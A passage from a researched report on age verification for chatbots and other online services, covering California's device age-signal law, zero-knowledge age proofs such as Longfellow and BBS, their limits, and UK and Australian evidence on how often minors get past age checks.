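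- under 13
- 13 to 15
- 16 or 17
- 18 or over.

The brackets match those in the state's consumer privacy law, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). An app's developer must request the signal from the operating system or the app store when the user downloads and launches the app. From then on, the law treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. The penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child, or up to $7,500 if the violation is intentional.

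The service learns only the user's age bracket. The operating system provider, acting as the issuer, learns the birth date or age that someone entered. It or the app store also learns which apps request the signal, though they mostly know already which apps are on the device. An eavesdropper should learn nothing about the user's age, because the Act calls for a secure connection.

The age bracket can reveal a user's exact birth date if a developer requests it often enough. The Act lets a developer ask for the signal again from time to time, and one that asked every day would see the day a user moved from "13 to 15" to "16 or 17". An "over 18" token cannot leak the birth date this way if the phone obtains it well after the user's 18th birthday.

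The signal also reaches many companies that don't need it. The Act requires developers in general to request it, with no exception for apps that treat all ages alike, such as a calculator or flashlight. Every app that a ten-year-old opens therefore receives a signal that the user is under 13, whereas under a token system adults prove their age only where it matters and children prove nothing. Developers may use the signal only to comply with the law, but that restriction protects users less than never sending the data.

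#### An unchecked birth date

The Act requires an adult or a parent to "indicate" the main user's age but does not require anyone to check the answer. The digital rights group EFF, which considers the law unconstitutional, agrees that it does not require age verification. The Act also protects operating system providers and developers from liability for a wrong signal if they made a good-faith effort to comply, so it gives them little reason to demand more than a typed date.

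*AB 1856* (2026), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that asking users to enter a birth date "provides no real verification" because a minor can easily lie. The Act tries to avoid this problem by having a parent enter the date. That should work fairly well for an eight-year-old whose mother sets up the tablet, but much less well for a 16-year-old who sets up his own laptop. If the date is wrong, the error reaches every app on the device.

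An operating system could actually check a user's age. Lueks and colleagues mention reports that Apple is experimenting with age assurance built into the iPhone's software. If the phone did the checking itself, the data would not have to leave it. But the Act doesn't require the signal to show whether anyone checked the user's age, so a chatbot company would receive the same "18 or over" either way. A signed credential at least lets the company decide which issuers to trust.

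If a developer has its own "clear and convincing" information that a user's age differs from the signal, it must use that information instead. Chatbot companies are more likely than most developers to have such information, since users tell chatbots about their school day. The Act doesn't specify whether a child's statement in a chat is convincing enough, and its only examples concern age information attached to accounts.

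#### Why the signal stops at the browser

The Act covers software that people run on a device, not websites. Its first version, in 2025, covered any online service. The bill's author narrowed it to apps because of what the committee calls technical and policy complications, intending to deal with websites later. In April 2026 the committee proposed that browsers pass the signal to any website that the law requires to check ages. TechNet, a technology trade group, had already objected that websites, unlike apps, have no uniform way to meet such a duty. By July legislators had removed the language on browsers and websites. Alajaji (2026), writing to the state senate for EFF, withdrew the group's opposition, saying that the change had prevented "a massive expansion" of privacy and security risks.

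The final text leaves out websites and probably also bars browsers from volunteering a user's age bracket to a chatbot's website. A browser is an app, so its developer receives the age signal, but the Act forbids sharing it with others for a purpose that the Act does not require.

If a company runs both an app and a website, receiving the signal through the app also gives it actual knowledge under the Act when the same user creates or logs in to an account on the website. A 15-year-old who installed the chatbot's app would therefore also be a known minor when logged in to the website, unlike one who had only ever used the website.

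The gap matters for chatbots because California's new chatbot law, SB 1119, refers to the signal. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company that chooses to determine its users' ages will mostly do so in its app, by receiving the signal and attaching it to the account. Where the signal can't establish an age, as in a browser, the company must meet a standard from the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed rules under that law permit facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether the user is a minor, but reject self-declaration. The rules are due by the end of the year.

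The same chatbot will therefore face different standards in its app and on its website. In the app, a birth date typed during phone setup is normally enough, while on the website the company may not accept a typed date at all. A 16-year-old whose phone lists him as an adult would get the adult version in the app, but if he used only the website, he would have to pass a face scan or show a document. The phone's age signal also wouldn't help much in New York, where the interim rule accepts a user's own statement of age only from those who say they are minors.

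### Enrollment, missing documents and logins

Tokens and credentials are only as reliable as the check that produced them. The best issuer for data minimization is an organization that already knows the person's age, such as a bank or a government office, because it doesn't have to collect anything new. An issuing company that scans passports ends up with the same sensitive files as Persona, though from one scan instead of one per service.

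The issuer could also estimate the user's age from a selfie, but a 15-year-old whom the software takes for 30 would then receive a whole batch of valid tokens to use at any service that accepts them. A service that accepts several issuers gives minors several chances to be wrongly approved. If three issuers each wrongly approved 5% of the 17-year-olds who applied, and their errors were independent, about 14% of those who tried all three would succeed with at least one. Stronger cryptography would not stop an adult from enrolling and handing the phone to a child.

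Some people, especially minors, have no document to enroll with. This causes the most trouble when the age limit is below 18, since a 16-year-old may be unable to prove that she is at least 16. Rescorla and colleagues think that a parent's consent or declaration will often be the most practical option. A wallet also requires a phone that can run it, and Lueks and colleagues warn that strict device requirements could harm open-source and alternative operating systems. California's Act exempts operating systems whose license lets anyone copy and change them, so a teenager who installs one on a laptop sends no age signal.

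*Age Assurance Rules* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a guide for regulators, recommends that services offer several methods, because some people cannot complete a face scan and others object to a particular method. It also recommends that a user who is wrongly rejected should not have to disclose substantially more personal data to appeal. That will be hard to follow for an adult who looks young and has no wallet, since the usual next step is a passport scan. People with the right documents and a recent phone will get the most private method, and the rest will keep sending selfies to age-check providers.

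Even a perfect token cannot hide what the service learns by other means. The service still sees the user's network address, unless the user hides it by routing traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) or an anonymity network such as Tor. It also uses a cookie to recognize the browser during the visit. Most chatbot users log in, often with an email address and sometimes a payment card, and then share personal details in their conversations.

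For a logged-in user, it makes little difference whether the chatbot company can link two tokens, because it can already link her visits through her account. One token would be enough, since the company can store an age flag after the first check. She still benefits because the company never sees her passport and, if the token is blind-signed, her bank or government doesn't learn that she uses a companion chatbot. Someone without an account gains more, because she can show that she is an adult at each visit without the tokens linking her conversations, though her network address still might.

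## What do zero-knowledge proofs add, and what do they leave exposed?

Single-use copies of a wallet credential stop services from linking a user's visits, but the issuer can still trace the copies. They also create a lot of work, according to slides from Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute (2026), because issuers have to produce and manage them in batches and wallets need many keys. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems by letting the phone prove to the service that it has the issuer's signature, the salted hashes and its own public key without revealing them.

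### Proving a secret without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover (here the phone) and a verifier (the service). It has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

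A scheme by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how this is possible. The phone has a secret number *x* = 7 and publishes *y* = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. Real keys are enormously larger, and nobody knows a practical way to work out *x* from *y* for them on today's computers. The phone proves it knows *x* as follows.

1. The phone picks a random number *r* = 4 and sends *t* = 2⁴ mod 23 = 16.
2. The service replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say *c* = 3.
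3. The phone calculates *r* + *c* × *x* = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps mod 23, so it subtracts 22 and sends *s* = 3.
4. The service checks that 2ˢ equals *t* × *y*ᶜ mod 23. Here 2³ = 8, and 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which is also 8 mod 23.

The scheme is complete because 2ʳ⁺ᶜˣ always equals 2ʳ × (2ˣ)ᶜ. It is sound because a phone that could answer two different challenges for the same *t* could calculate *x* from the two answers. A phone without *x* can therefore prepare for only one challenge, and its chance of passing is 1 in 11 here and practically zero with real keys.

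The scheme is zero-knowledge because the service could have invented the exchange. It could choose *s* = 5 and *c* = 2 first and work backward to *t* = 4, and these values would pass the check. Invented records look just like real ones, so a real one can't reveal anything about *x*. A real exchange convinces the service only because the phone had to send *t* before it saw the challenge.

This example would still let a service recognize a returning visitor, because the public key *y* never changes. An age proof has to hide that key as well.

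### The statement an age proof makes

The phone's secrets are a credential *C*, the issuer's signature *S* on it, and a signature *D* that the phone has just made with its own key. The service knows the issuer's public key, today's date and a random number *n* that it made up for this session. The phone proves that it knows *C*, *S* and *D* such that:

- *S* is a valid signature on *C* under the issuer's public key
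- the birth date in *C* plus 18 years is no later than today
- today falls within the validity period in *C*
- *D* is a valid signature on *n* under the device key that *C* contains.

The last condition ties the proof to this phone and this session, so a credential copied to another phone won't work, and neither will a replayed proof. The EU's age verification app simplifies the second condition. According to *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Age Verification Solution*, an annex to the app's specification, the phone proves that the issuer signed an "over 18" field with the value "true", which avoids date arithmetic.

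A zero-knowledge proof hides everything that made visits linkable under selective disclosure, including the expiry date, which can identify a credential if it is precise to the second. The phone also uses new random numbers for each proof, so two proofs from the same credential share nothing recognizable. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* (2026) explains that this protection must hold even if the service and the issuer cooperate or are the same organization. They then cannot tell the user apart from anyone else who holds a credential from that issuer.

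### Circuits for the signatures that governments already use

Many government issuers sign digital IDs with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme that was not designed for zero-knowledge proofs. To prove something about such a signature, engineers rewrite the signature check as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. The phone proves that it knows inputs for which the circuit outputs "true". The circuit also has to hash the credential and find the age field in it.

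For years, zero-knowledge proofs about ordinary signatures were too slow to be useful. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) cites two earlier systems that took about one to three minutes per proof. One obstacle was that ECDSA's arithmetic does not suit the fast algorithms that proof systems rely on, and emulating it in arithmetic that does took 40 to 100 times as many operations.

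Frigo and shelat, who work at Google, found a way to run those algorithms almost directly on ECDSA's own numbers. They also split the proof into two layers. The first, an older technique called sumcheck, condenses the check of a large circuit into a short transcript but hides nothing. The phone therefore commits to the transcript in scrambled form instead of sending it, and uses the second layer, a zero-knowledge system called Ligero, to prove that the hidden transcript would pass. Because Ligero handles only the short transcript, proving a hash this way is about 20 times faster than with Ligero alone.

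Few users would notice the wait for a zero-knowledge proof on a Pixel 6 Pro, a phone from 2021. A proof of one ECDSA signature took 80 milliseconds. A proof for a simple 183-byte credential took 470 milliseconds and came to 291 KB, and one for the standard format of mobile driver's licenses took 1.2 seconds. Most of the 1.2 seconds comes from the format, which eID Privacy's *Crescent Longfellow Showdown* (2025) identifies as the largest source of overhead. Checking the proof took 0.68 seconds on the same phone.

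The scheme, known as Longfellow, needs no trusted setup. A trusted setup generates shared parameters from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frigo and shelat doubted that every state, wallet maker and website could agree on one set of parameters. Microsoft's rival scheme, Crescent, needs up to 1.1 GB of such parameters. It also prepares each credential once, which took 20 seconds for one common format and 140 seconds for a mobile driver's license on a workstation. After that, each use takes only about a second and sends far less data than Longfellow does.

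Both schemes rely on intricate, hand-optimized code in which a mistake could let forged proofs through. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Longfellow and found serious flaws, which Longfellow's developers corrected. eID Privacy classes Longfellow as safe against quantum computers, but this applies only to the proof. A quantum computer could still forge the issuer's ECDSA signature, which the proof relies on.

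### Signatures built for proofs

The other route replaces the issuer's signature with one designed for zero-knowledge proofs, the best known being BBS. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026) describes how an issuer signs a whole list of facts with one short signature, from which the holder can derive a proof that reveals any subset of them. The proof needs no circuit because the signature's own algebra supports it, much as in the Schnorr example.

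Zero-knowledge proofs are fast. On a server processor, Frigo and shelat measured 10 milliseconds to make a BBS proof from a credential with 100 facts and 8 milliseconds to check it. Their own proof of an ECDSA signature took 59 milliseconds to make. The BBS figure leaves out tasks such as checking the expiry date. IRTF's *Blind BBS Signatures* extension lets the holder attach further proofs about a hidden fact, such as that a birth date falls before a certain day.

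BBS on its own cannot show that a credential belongs to a particular phone. Phones keep their most sensitive keys in a secure element, a chip that signs messages but is designed never to release the key, and these chips support only older signature schemes such as RSA and ECDSA. According to the Hasso Plattner Institute (2025), researchers found a theoretical solution in 2010 and a standard for the chips followed in 2013, but manufacturers never implemented it, and the chips already in use cannot be upgraded. Many government issuers have the same problem with their signing equipment. Longfellow avoids both obstacles because the secure element makes an ordinary ECDSA signature, which the phone then hides inside the proof.

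| | Longfellow | Crescent | BBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's signature | ECDSA, unchanged | Existing signatures | New |
| Time to make a proof | 1.2 s on a 2021 phone | About 1 s, after long preparation | 0.01 s on a server |
| Data sent | About 300 KB | 1 to 15 KB | A few KB |
| Trusted setup | No | Yes | No |
| Works with today's secure elements | Yes | Yes | Only with an additional proof |

Longfellow is the furthest along. The age app's designers write that Google has reportedly built it into Google Wallet and that the dating app Bumble will use it. In November 2025, eID Privacy found no documented use of Crescent. BBS was still a draft standard in January 2026, and a credential format for it, IETF's *JWP-BBS* (2026), was still in draft that July.

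The EU allows for both circuits and signatures such as BBS in its wallets, with a technical specification for each (TS13 and TS14, respectively). For the age app, the designers compared five schemes and judged Longfellow the most promising because issuers would not have to change anything. Two hybrid versions of BBS solved the problem with the phone's chip but still required changes to existing systems.

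The annex describes Longfellow as an "experimental feature" that has not been peer-reviewed, so national versions of the app may start with single-use attestations instead.

### Revocation can bring the link back

An issuer has to be able to cancel a credential, for example when someone steals the phone or a clerk has entered the wrong birth date. A common method is a public list with one position per credential, which the service checks at each visit. But the position acts as a serial number, so two services that receive the same list name and position can tell that they have the same visitor, even if the rest of the credential hides her identity. If the service asks the issuer directly instead, the issuer learns which service she is visiting.

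*ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder et al., 2026) moves the revocation lookup to the phone. The issuer publishes a register of revoked credentials as a hash tree, hashing the entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Anyone with an entry and the 50 neighboring hashes on its way up can recompute the root. The wallet downloads the register and proves in zero knowledge that its own entry leads to the current root and has no revocation mark. It must also prove that this entry belongs to the credential behind the age proof, because otherwise the holder of a revoked credential could use someone else's unmarked entry.

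Herbke and colleagues built this into a modified version of the EU's reference wallet, using BBS-type credentials. On an iPhone 13 Pro, the median time from receiving the request to learning the service's decision was 2.3 seconds over 60 trials. The service accepted all 60 proofs and rejected all 60 attempts to replay them.

A flatter tree with five levels instead of 50 made proofs almost six times slower on a desktop computer because each level took so much more work. With the flatter tree, proofs took more than a second on all ten phones tested and 10.4 seconds on a Galaxy A54.

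Keeping the register up to date is the larger burden. With the flatter tree, a register of 100,000 revoked credentials took up 94 MB, or 38 MB compressed, and Herbke and colleagues estimate almost a gigabyte for a million. After the first download, the wallet needs only the changes, and an update of five entries took 1.4 KB. A wallet with an outdated register has to decline the check, so an adult who has been offline for a while could fail it.

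The privacy guarantee assumes that certain values visible to the service do not reveal which credential produced them, though nobody has yet proved this for the prototype's hash function. It doesn't cover cooperation between the issuer and the service, or the traffic when the wallet fetches an update, which can reveal an imminent age check if the wallet fetches it just before the check. The guarantee also protects only the revocation check. In a test with an ordinary credential format, the service linked two visits through the issuer's unchanged signed message, although the revocation proofs were different each time.

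Age credentials may not need revocation checks. Someone over 18 stays over 18, so an issuer would revoke the credential only after a theft or a mistake. If credentials expire after a few weeks, a stolen one soon becomes useless without anyone checking a register. A unique expiry date could help identify the holder, so credentials issued in the same period must share one, or the proof must hide it. Short expiry also means that the wallet contacts the issuer more often.

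### What the proof cannot hide or repair

A zero-knowledge proof is no better than a token at preventing mistakes at enrollment. Unlinkability also makes those mistakes harder to correct, because a chatbot company that later discovers a user is 15 cannot tell the issuer which credential to cancel.

The service learns who issued the credential because it has to know whose signature it is checking. That matters little if the issuer is a national government that has issued tens of millions of credentials. But a credential from a small state or a local bank reveals roughly where the user lives and narrows the group she could belong to from millions of people to thousands. ISO/IEC's draft standard on zero-knowledge proofs lists the anonymity of the issuing authority as a privacy requirement. The phone could meet it by proving that the signature comes from an issuer on a public list without revealing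 which one, but the service would then have to trust every issuer on the list equally.

The user's network address also remains visible, as it does with tokens. Tor can hide it, but Porcelli notes that websites already challenge Tor users more often than others.

Unlinkable proofs also depend heavily on the phone's hardware. If someone extracted the key of one adult's credential from a faulty secure element and put it into an app, thousands of minors could make valid proofs, and no service would notice that they all came from one credential. With ordinary credentials, an issuer can spot a copied one and cancel it. Frigo and shelat call abuse on this scale the "most critical impediment" to anonymous credentials, and the secure element is the main defense against it.

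Finally, the service decides what to ask. A zero-knowledge system can prove nationality or home town as well as age, and a user who wants access may agree to any request. Even questions about age alone can reveal too much if the wallet accepts any cutoff date. A company that can link a user's visits, as a chatbot company can through her account, could ask whether she was born before 1990, then before 1985 or 1995 depending on the answer, and so on. Sixteen well-chosen questions are enough to identify one birth date among the 36,500 in a century. The EU app is safer in this respect because the issuer signs only a few fixed age thresholds.

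### Bellovin's objection and the replies

Steven Bellovin, an emeritus computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the cryptography is the easy part. In *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification—and Its Limitations* (2025), he sketches a workable system but calls the legal, economic and social obstacles "formidable, and possibly insurmountable", especially in some countries.

Bellovin considers getting a credential at all the largest obstacle. Somebody has to turn a birth certificate or passport into a digital credential, and the United States and the United Kingdom have no national identity card. He imagines Chris, an elderly rural American who doesn't drive. Chris would have to find an old birth certificate, persuade an adult child to drive 80 kilometers or more to a motor vehicles office, and perhaps explain why an ID is suddenly necessary. Chris doesn't own a computer, so would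 then need somewhere to keep the credential.

Bellovin concedes that all of this applies equally to age checks that don't protect privacy. Someone without a passport can't upload a scan of one either, so his objection is to any system that relies on documents. How much it matters depends on the alternatives a law allows. A 2020 survey cited in Rescorla and Cooper's 2025 comments to New York's attorney general, *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, found that 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government photo ID, against 4% of those aged 20 to 24. Under a law that accepted only credentials, those adults could not get access. Under New York's chatbot law they could take a face scan or use the restricted version, although face scans fail most often for people of that age.

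His second argument concerns incentives. In the scheme he describes, people have a reason not to share a credential because sharing it gives away the key to everything else they use it for. If the credential proves only age, many won't mind sharing it. To make it valuable enough to protect, it would have to be used for bank accounts or employment as well, and a government that can revoke it could then cut a person off from all of these at once. Secure elements, chips that prevent users from copying their keys, weaken this argument considerably. But they replace a social safeguard with dependence on phone manufacturers, and people who go online at a public library have no such chip to use.

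Bellovin's argument about audits is the most directly relevant to data minimization. Users who want to cheat will look for the most careless issuer, so governments will have to inspect issuers, and inspectors will need logs. He expects these logs to include names, addresses, ages and the documents people showed. A motor vehicles office already keeps these records, but a private issuer would have to retain data it could otherwise delete.

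The replies are mostly about how much these problems matter, since few people dispute the cryptography. In July 2026, someone asked on a cryptography mailing list whether anonymous age verification is possible even in principle. Bellovin (2026) replied in *Anonymous age verification* that it is, if people can give an issuer suitable evidence, which is easier in some places than in others. The EU is one of the easier places, since its members must offer every resident a digital wallet. Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues are more skeptical in *Limitations and Pitfalls of Integrating PETs in Online Age Verification*. They list privacy, freedom of information and the balance of power as things that age checks endanger, and a zero-knowledge proof helps only with privacy.

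Rescorla and Cooper, by contrast, want New York to make zero-knowledge proofs compulsory. They argue that users cannot easily verify whether a company has deleted their data, whereas a proof leaves the company with nothing sensitive to delete. They propose requiring social media platforms to offer the method once one of the state's two leading phone systems supports it through a public specification. Google Wallet may already be close to meeting that condition. The draft rules only allowed such proofs, as one way to provide an option without government ID. Rescorla and Cooper warn that a platform could instead offer a cheap alternative that wrongly rejects many adults and then ask them for ID.

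## How often do minors get past age checks, and does privacy make it easier?

One concern about anonymous credentials is that an adult could vouch for hundreds of minors without anyone noticing. Surveys from the UK and Australia suggest that minors rarely need such an elaborate workaround. Many kept their access because nobody had checked their age, they had entered a false birthday, or they had moved to a site without checks.

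Winecoff and Cooper distinguish a method's resistance to circumvention from its accuracy, which is how often it is right when nobody tries to cheat. If a face scan estimates that a 16-year-old is 19 and she did nothing to fool it, she has not circumvented the check, although surveys often count her with minors who did. Minors can defeat an age check at five points: their claimed age, the evidence for it, the credential issued after the check, the location the service detects, or the market, by using a service that doesn't check.

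Studies also need to measure attempts, successes and lasting effects separately. If 5% of teenagers have beaten a check, that figure doesn't show how many tried, or whether those who failed gave up or went elsewhere.

### False birthdays and missing checks

Since December 10, 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the rule took effect and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%.

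Children who still had accounts could give more than one reason. Half (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had listed an age of 16 or over, and 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Help from parents and VPNs were less common. eSafety suggests that children had little need for workarounds, so these figures probably understate how often they would try them against stricter checks.

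Removing accounts doesn't help much if children can open new ones. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March. But the regulator criticized weak measures against new under-16 accounts in its compliance review, which is summarized in eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*.

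A service that also infers age from behavior should catch users who enter a false birthday. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) tested this by comparing the number of UK users that four such social media services reported treating as children with Ofcom's own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which may mean that they had missed a large share of the children. Ofcom's estimates include logged-out users and the services' figures generally don't, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier test in which ChatGPT never moved testers posing as a young adolescent out of accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

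### Someone else's face or document

A minor can try to fool an age check by showing the camera a picture or video of an adult, using a borrowed or forged ID, or asking an adult to take the check. Liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is present, is the main defense against pictures, but it doesn't stop an adult from taking the check for a minor.

The Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom that people had tried fake driving licenses generated online and characters from computer games, but that such attacks usually succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. The trade body's members sell age checks, so they have an interest in blaming how services set them up. But Ofcom did find weak setups. Two of the four dating services it examined had no liveness detection, and four of five social media services that used face scans to restrict access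 to adult content had no challenge age.

In a survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 16% of British 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around checks such as face scans and photo ID, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Ofcom says the 5% may be an underestimate, since teenagers may not admit this to a researcher, and that it has no reliable evidence on how widely children get around checks overall.

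A survey by the data company Pureprofile comes closer to measuring a success rate. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that 31% of Australian children had ever done a face scan to prove their age, and close to half of those, or roughly 15% of all the children surveyed, said they had passed as older than 16. The figure includes both deceit and estimation error, which is large near a limit of 16. It also reflects repeated attempts, since eSafety found that platforms allowed unlimited face scans, according to SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches*. To limit attempts, a service has to keep some record of them.

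### VPNs and what drives people to them

A VPN can make a user in London appear to be in a country without age checks. After the UK's child safety duties took effect on July 25, 2025, the estimated number of daily VPN app users rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million, and Ofcom found that it had stayed above its earlier level. These estimates cover people of all ages and don't show why anyone used a VPN.

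Ofcom surveyed 2,167 children aged 11 to 17 in March 2026. A quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had done so to reach content or features meant for older people. In an October 2025 survey, 4% of parents said their child had begun using a VPN in the previous three months. Research by the charity Internet Matters found that 7% of the children who admitted getting past age checks had used a VPN. VPNs seem to be a minor route past age checks for children.

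Adults probably account for much of the increase in VPN use, and privacy is one of their main reasons. In an Ofcom survey of people aged 16 and over who use online pornography, 96% of those who had not proved their age because they had ways around the checks mentioned concerns about their personal data. In this group, a lack of privacy encourages circumvention. A check that people trusted would remove one motive for it and make the remaining VPN traffic a better indicator of what minors do.

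A VPN only gets around rules that differ from place to place. If a chatbot company applied New York's restrictions to everyone in the world until they proved their age, a VPN wouldn't help a New York teenager. A company that tries to catch VPN users instead may have to collect precise location data from their devices, as Rescorla and Cooper pointed out in their comments on New York's draft rules. That would add a lot of data collection to a check that was supposed to collect little.

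### Moving to services that don't check

The best evidence of what children do when an age check stops them comes from tracking software rather than surveys. Ofcom had 701 children aged 8 to 14 install a tracker that recorded the websites and apps they visited over 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks. The other half, 4% of all the children, visited sites without checks and most likely saw pornography.

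Most visits (87%) lasted under 30 seconds. Ofcom thinks many children were moving quickly from site to site to find one that would let them in. Five of the children had also visited pornography sites in an earlier round of the study, before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight after it introduced checks. But a 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub in the earlier round went to 25 sites in the later one. Five children are too few for a general conclusion, but their visits show how a check can reduce use of one site without keeping a child away from pornography elsewhere.

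Only some of the wider public moved to pornography sites without age checks. Of 17 sites that never introduced checks, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Estimated total visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third, although part of that drop may be people using VPNs, whose visits weren't captured in the data.

A teenager restricted by a mainstream assistant could similarly turn to one of the pornographic or companion chatbots that ignore the law. Australia's evidence on this is only indirect, because its rule covers social media. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots three months after the rule began. Children had not replaced social media with chatbots by then, but this doesn't show how they would react to losing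 features of the chatbot itself.

### What minors use afterwards

Few of the measured outcomes changed as legislators had hoped.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: children who agree that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Australia: parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| UK: 15- to 17-year-olds who visited one of the three most popular dating apps in a month | 12% | 12% |
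| UK: 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% | 73% |

The rows on Australia come from eSafety and those on the UK from Ofcom. None of the comparisons has a control group, so other causes may have contributed. The dating figures come from fewer than 200 teenagers in each month, too few to rule out a modest fall. They also predate improvements the apps made after Ofcom intervened. However, visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app in December 2025, which suggests some of the teenagers got in.

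Australian children's use of social media fell by five percentage points, while their account ownership fell by ten, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. At the follow-up, 81.5% of 803 children had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. The rule bars accounts but not viewing, so a child who watches YouTube without logging in is not circumventing it. Use of some platforms grew, including Pinterest, from 16.6% to 21.8%, and Reddit, which is restricted, from 6.1% to 9.4%.

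The change in perceived norms may matter more in the long run, because children who think fewer of their friends are on social media have less reason to get around the rule. Parents' declining awareness is a concern, however, because hidden use is harder to supervise. The Australian government blames the companies. In June it said it would double the maximum penalty and let eSafety compel platforms to show what they had done, according to FBC News.

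### Lending an anonymous credential

Adults can also help after the check, by sharing an account or lending a phone that holds a credential. A mother who does this for her son is practically undetectable under any system, even one that collects passports. Privacy makes a difference mainly when lending happens on a larger scale.

Suppose a 19-year-old student wants to help 40 younger schoolmates get adult accounts with a chatbot. If the service checked passports and kept the passport numbers, it would notice that one passport had opened 40 accounts, but it would miss this if it had to delete the numbers at once. With unlinkable zero-knowledge proofs, the service receives 40 valid proofs that it can't link to one another, and the issuer sees none of them. Porcelli concedes that blind-signed tokens have the same weakness, because a rented token looks just like one that its owner uses. Renting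 has happened at Idena, which issued digital identities to people who passed tests proving they were human. There is little evidence on people lending credentials for age checks, partly because few people use credentials for these checks yet. Digital identity services handled only 2% of the checks completed on the pornography sites that Ofcom analyzed.

Several remedies would limit the student, but they would burden honest users to different degrees. The table applies to a service that accepts one issuer and requires one proof per account.

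| Remedy | Schoolmates he can help in a month | Cost in privacy or access |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 40, by giving them copies | None |
| Key locked in the phone's hardware | All 40, if he lends the phone or approves each request | Only phones that the system trusts will work |
| Face check on the phone at every use | All 40, if he is there each time | The phone stores a face template |
| Five tokens per person per month | 5 | The issuer keeps a count for each person |
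| One account per pseudonym | 1, if he has no account himself | The service can tell which accounts belong to one person |

Hardware binding stops mass copying but doesn't establish who is holding the phone. A PIN doesn't either, because the student can tell it to his friends. A face check makes him take part every time, and the phone does the comparison, so the service never receives the image. Similarly, according to Lueks and colleagues, Germany's approved systems for pornography must identify the person reliably and authenticate the user at each access. But none of these measures limits how many people a cooperative adult can help.

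Fixed quotas do. In Porcelli's design, the number *N* of separate visitors that one person can appear to be at a service in one period has an upper bound:

*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₘ

Here each *k* is the number of tokens that one of the *m* accepted issuers gives a person per period. A service that accepted three issuers with five tokens each would raise the student's limit from five to 15. An ordinary website needs a generous quota because every new session uses a token. A chatbot company needs only one token per account, so a quota of five a month would inconvenience few adults. But the accounts last beyond the month, so the student could still help 60 schoolmates in a year.

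A stricter method gives each person a separate pseudonym at each service. The phone combines a secret number with the service's name, for example by hashing them together, and sends the resulting code. A person's code stays the same at one service but is unrelated to their codes at other services. A proof must also show that the secret belongs to a valid credential, or the student could invent a new secret for each friend. The issuer must not know the secret, because it could then calculate each customer's code and look for it in the service's records.

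For most chatbot users, who log in anyway, the pseudonym reveals little. But it would harm a woman who keeps one account for work and another for questions about her divorce, because the company would learn that both are hers. The phone could limit this by changing the pseudonym every month, but then the student would also get a new allowance every month. Letting each pseudonym open two or three accounts seems a reasonable compromise for a chatbot.

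Europe's wallets cannot yet enforce such a limit. EU law requires them to generate a pseudonym for a particular service on request, but Porcelli explains that under the current design a user can hold several pseudonyms at one service and delete them, so the student could create another. The EU's two technical specifications for zero-knowledge proofs do not cover pseudonyms. The EU age app has the same gap. Its reusable zero-knowledge proofs prevent tracking but also allow unlimited lending. When it uses single-use attestations, the batch size limits lending, although batches are meant to protect privacy.

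A service can also look for signs that a user is a minor after the initial age check. Rescorla and colleagues consider behavioral signals better suited to this backup role than to the main check, and Ofcom advises services to consider repeating checks after events such as a new login or suspicious behavior. If an account verified as an adult's asks a chatbot for help with seventh-grade homework, the service could request a new proof of age without knowing who lent the first one. But it would have to keep analyzing the conversations of adults who have already proved their age.

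### Can a method catch 98% of attempts?

New York's rules require a 98% detection rate for "method circumvention", in the wording quoted by Biometric Update. The draft rules required certifiers to follow a recognized testing standard or, if none existed, to try various attacks "weighted to reflect the most prevalent risks".

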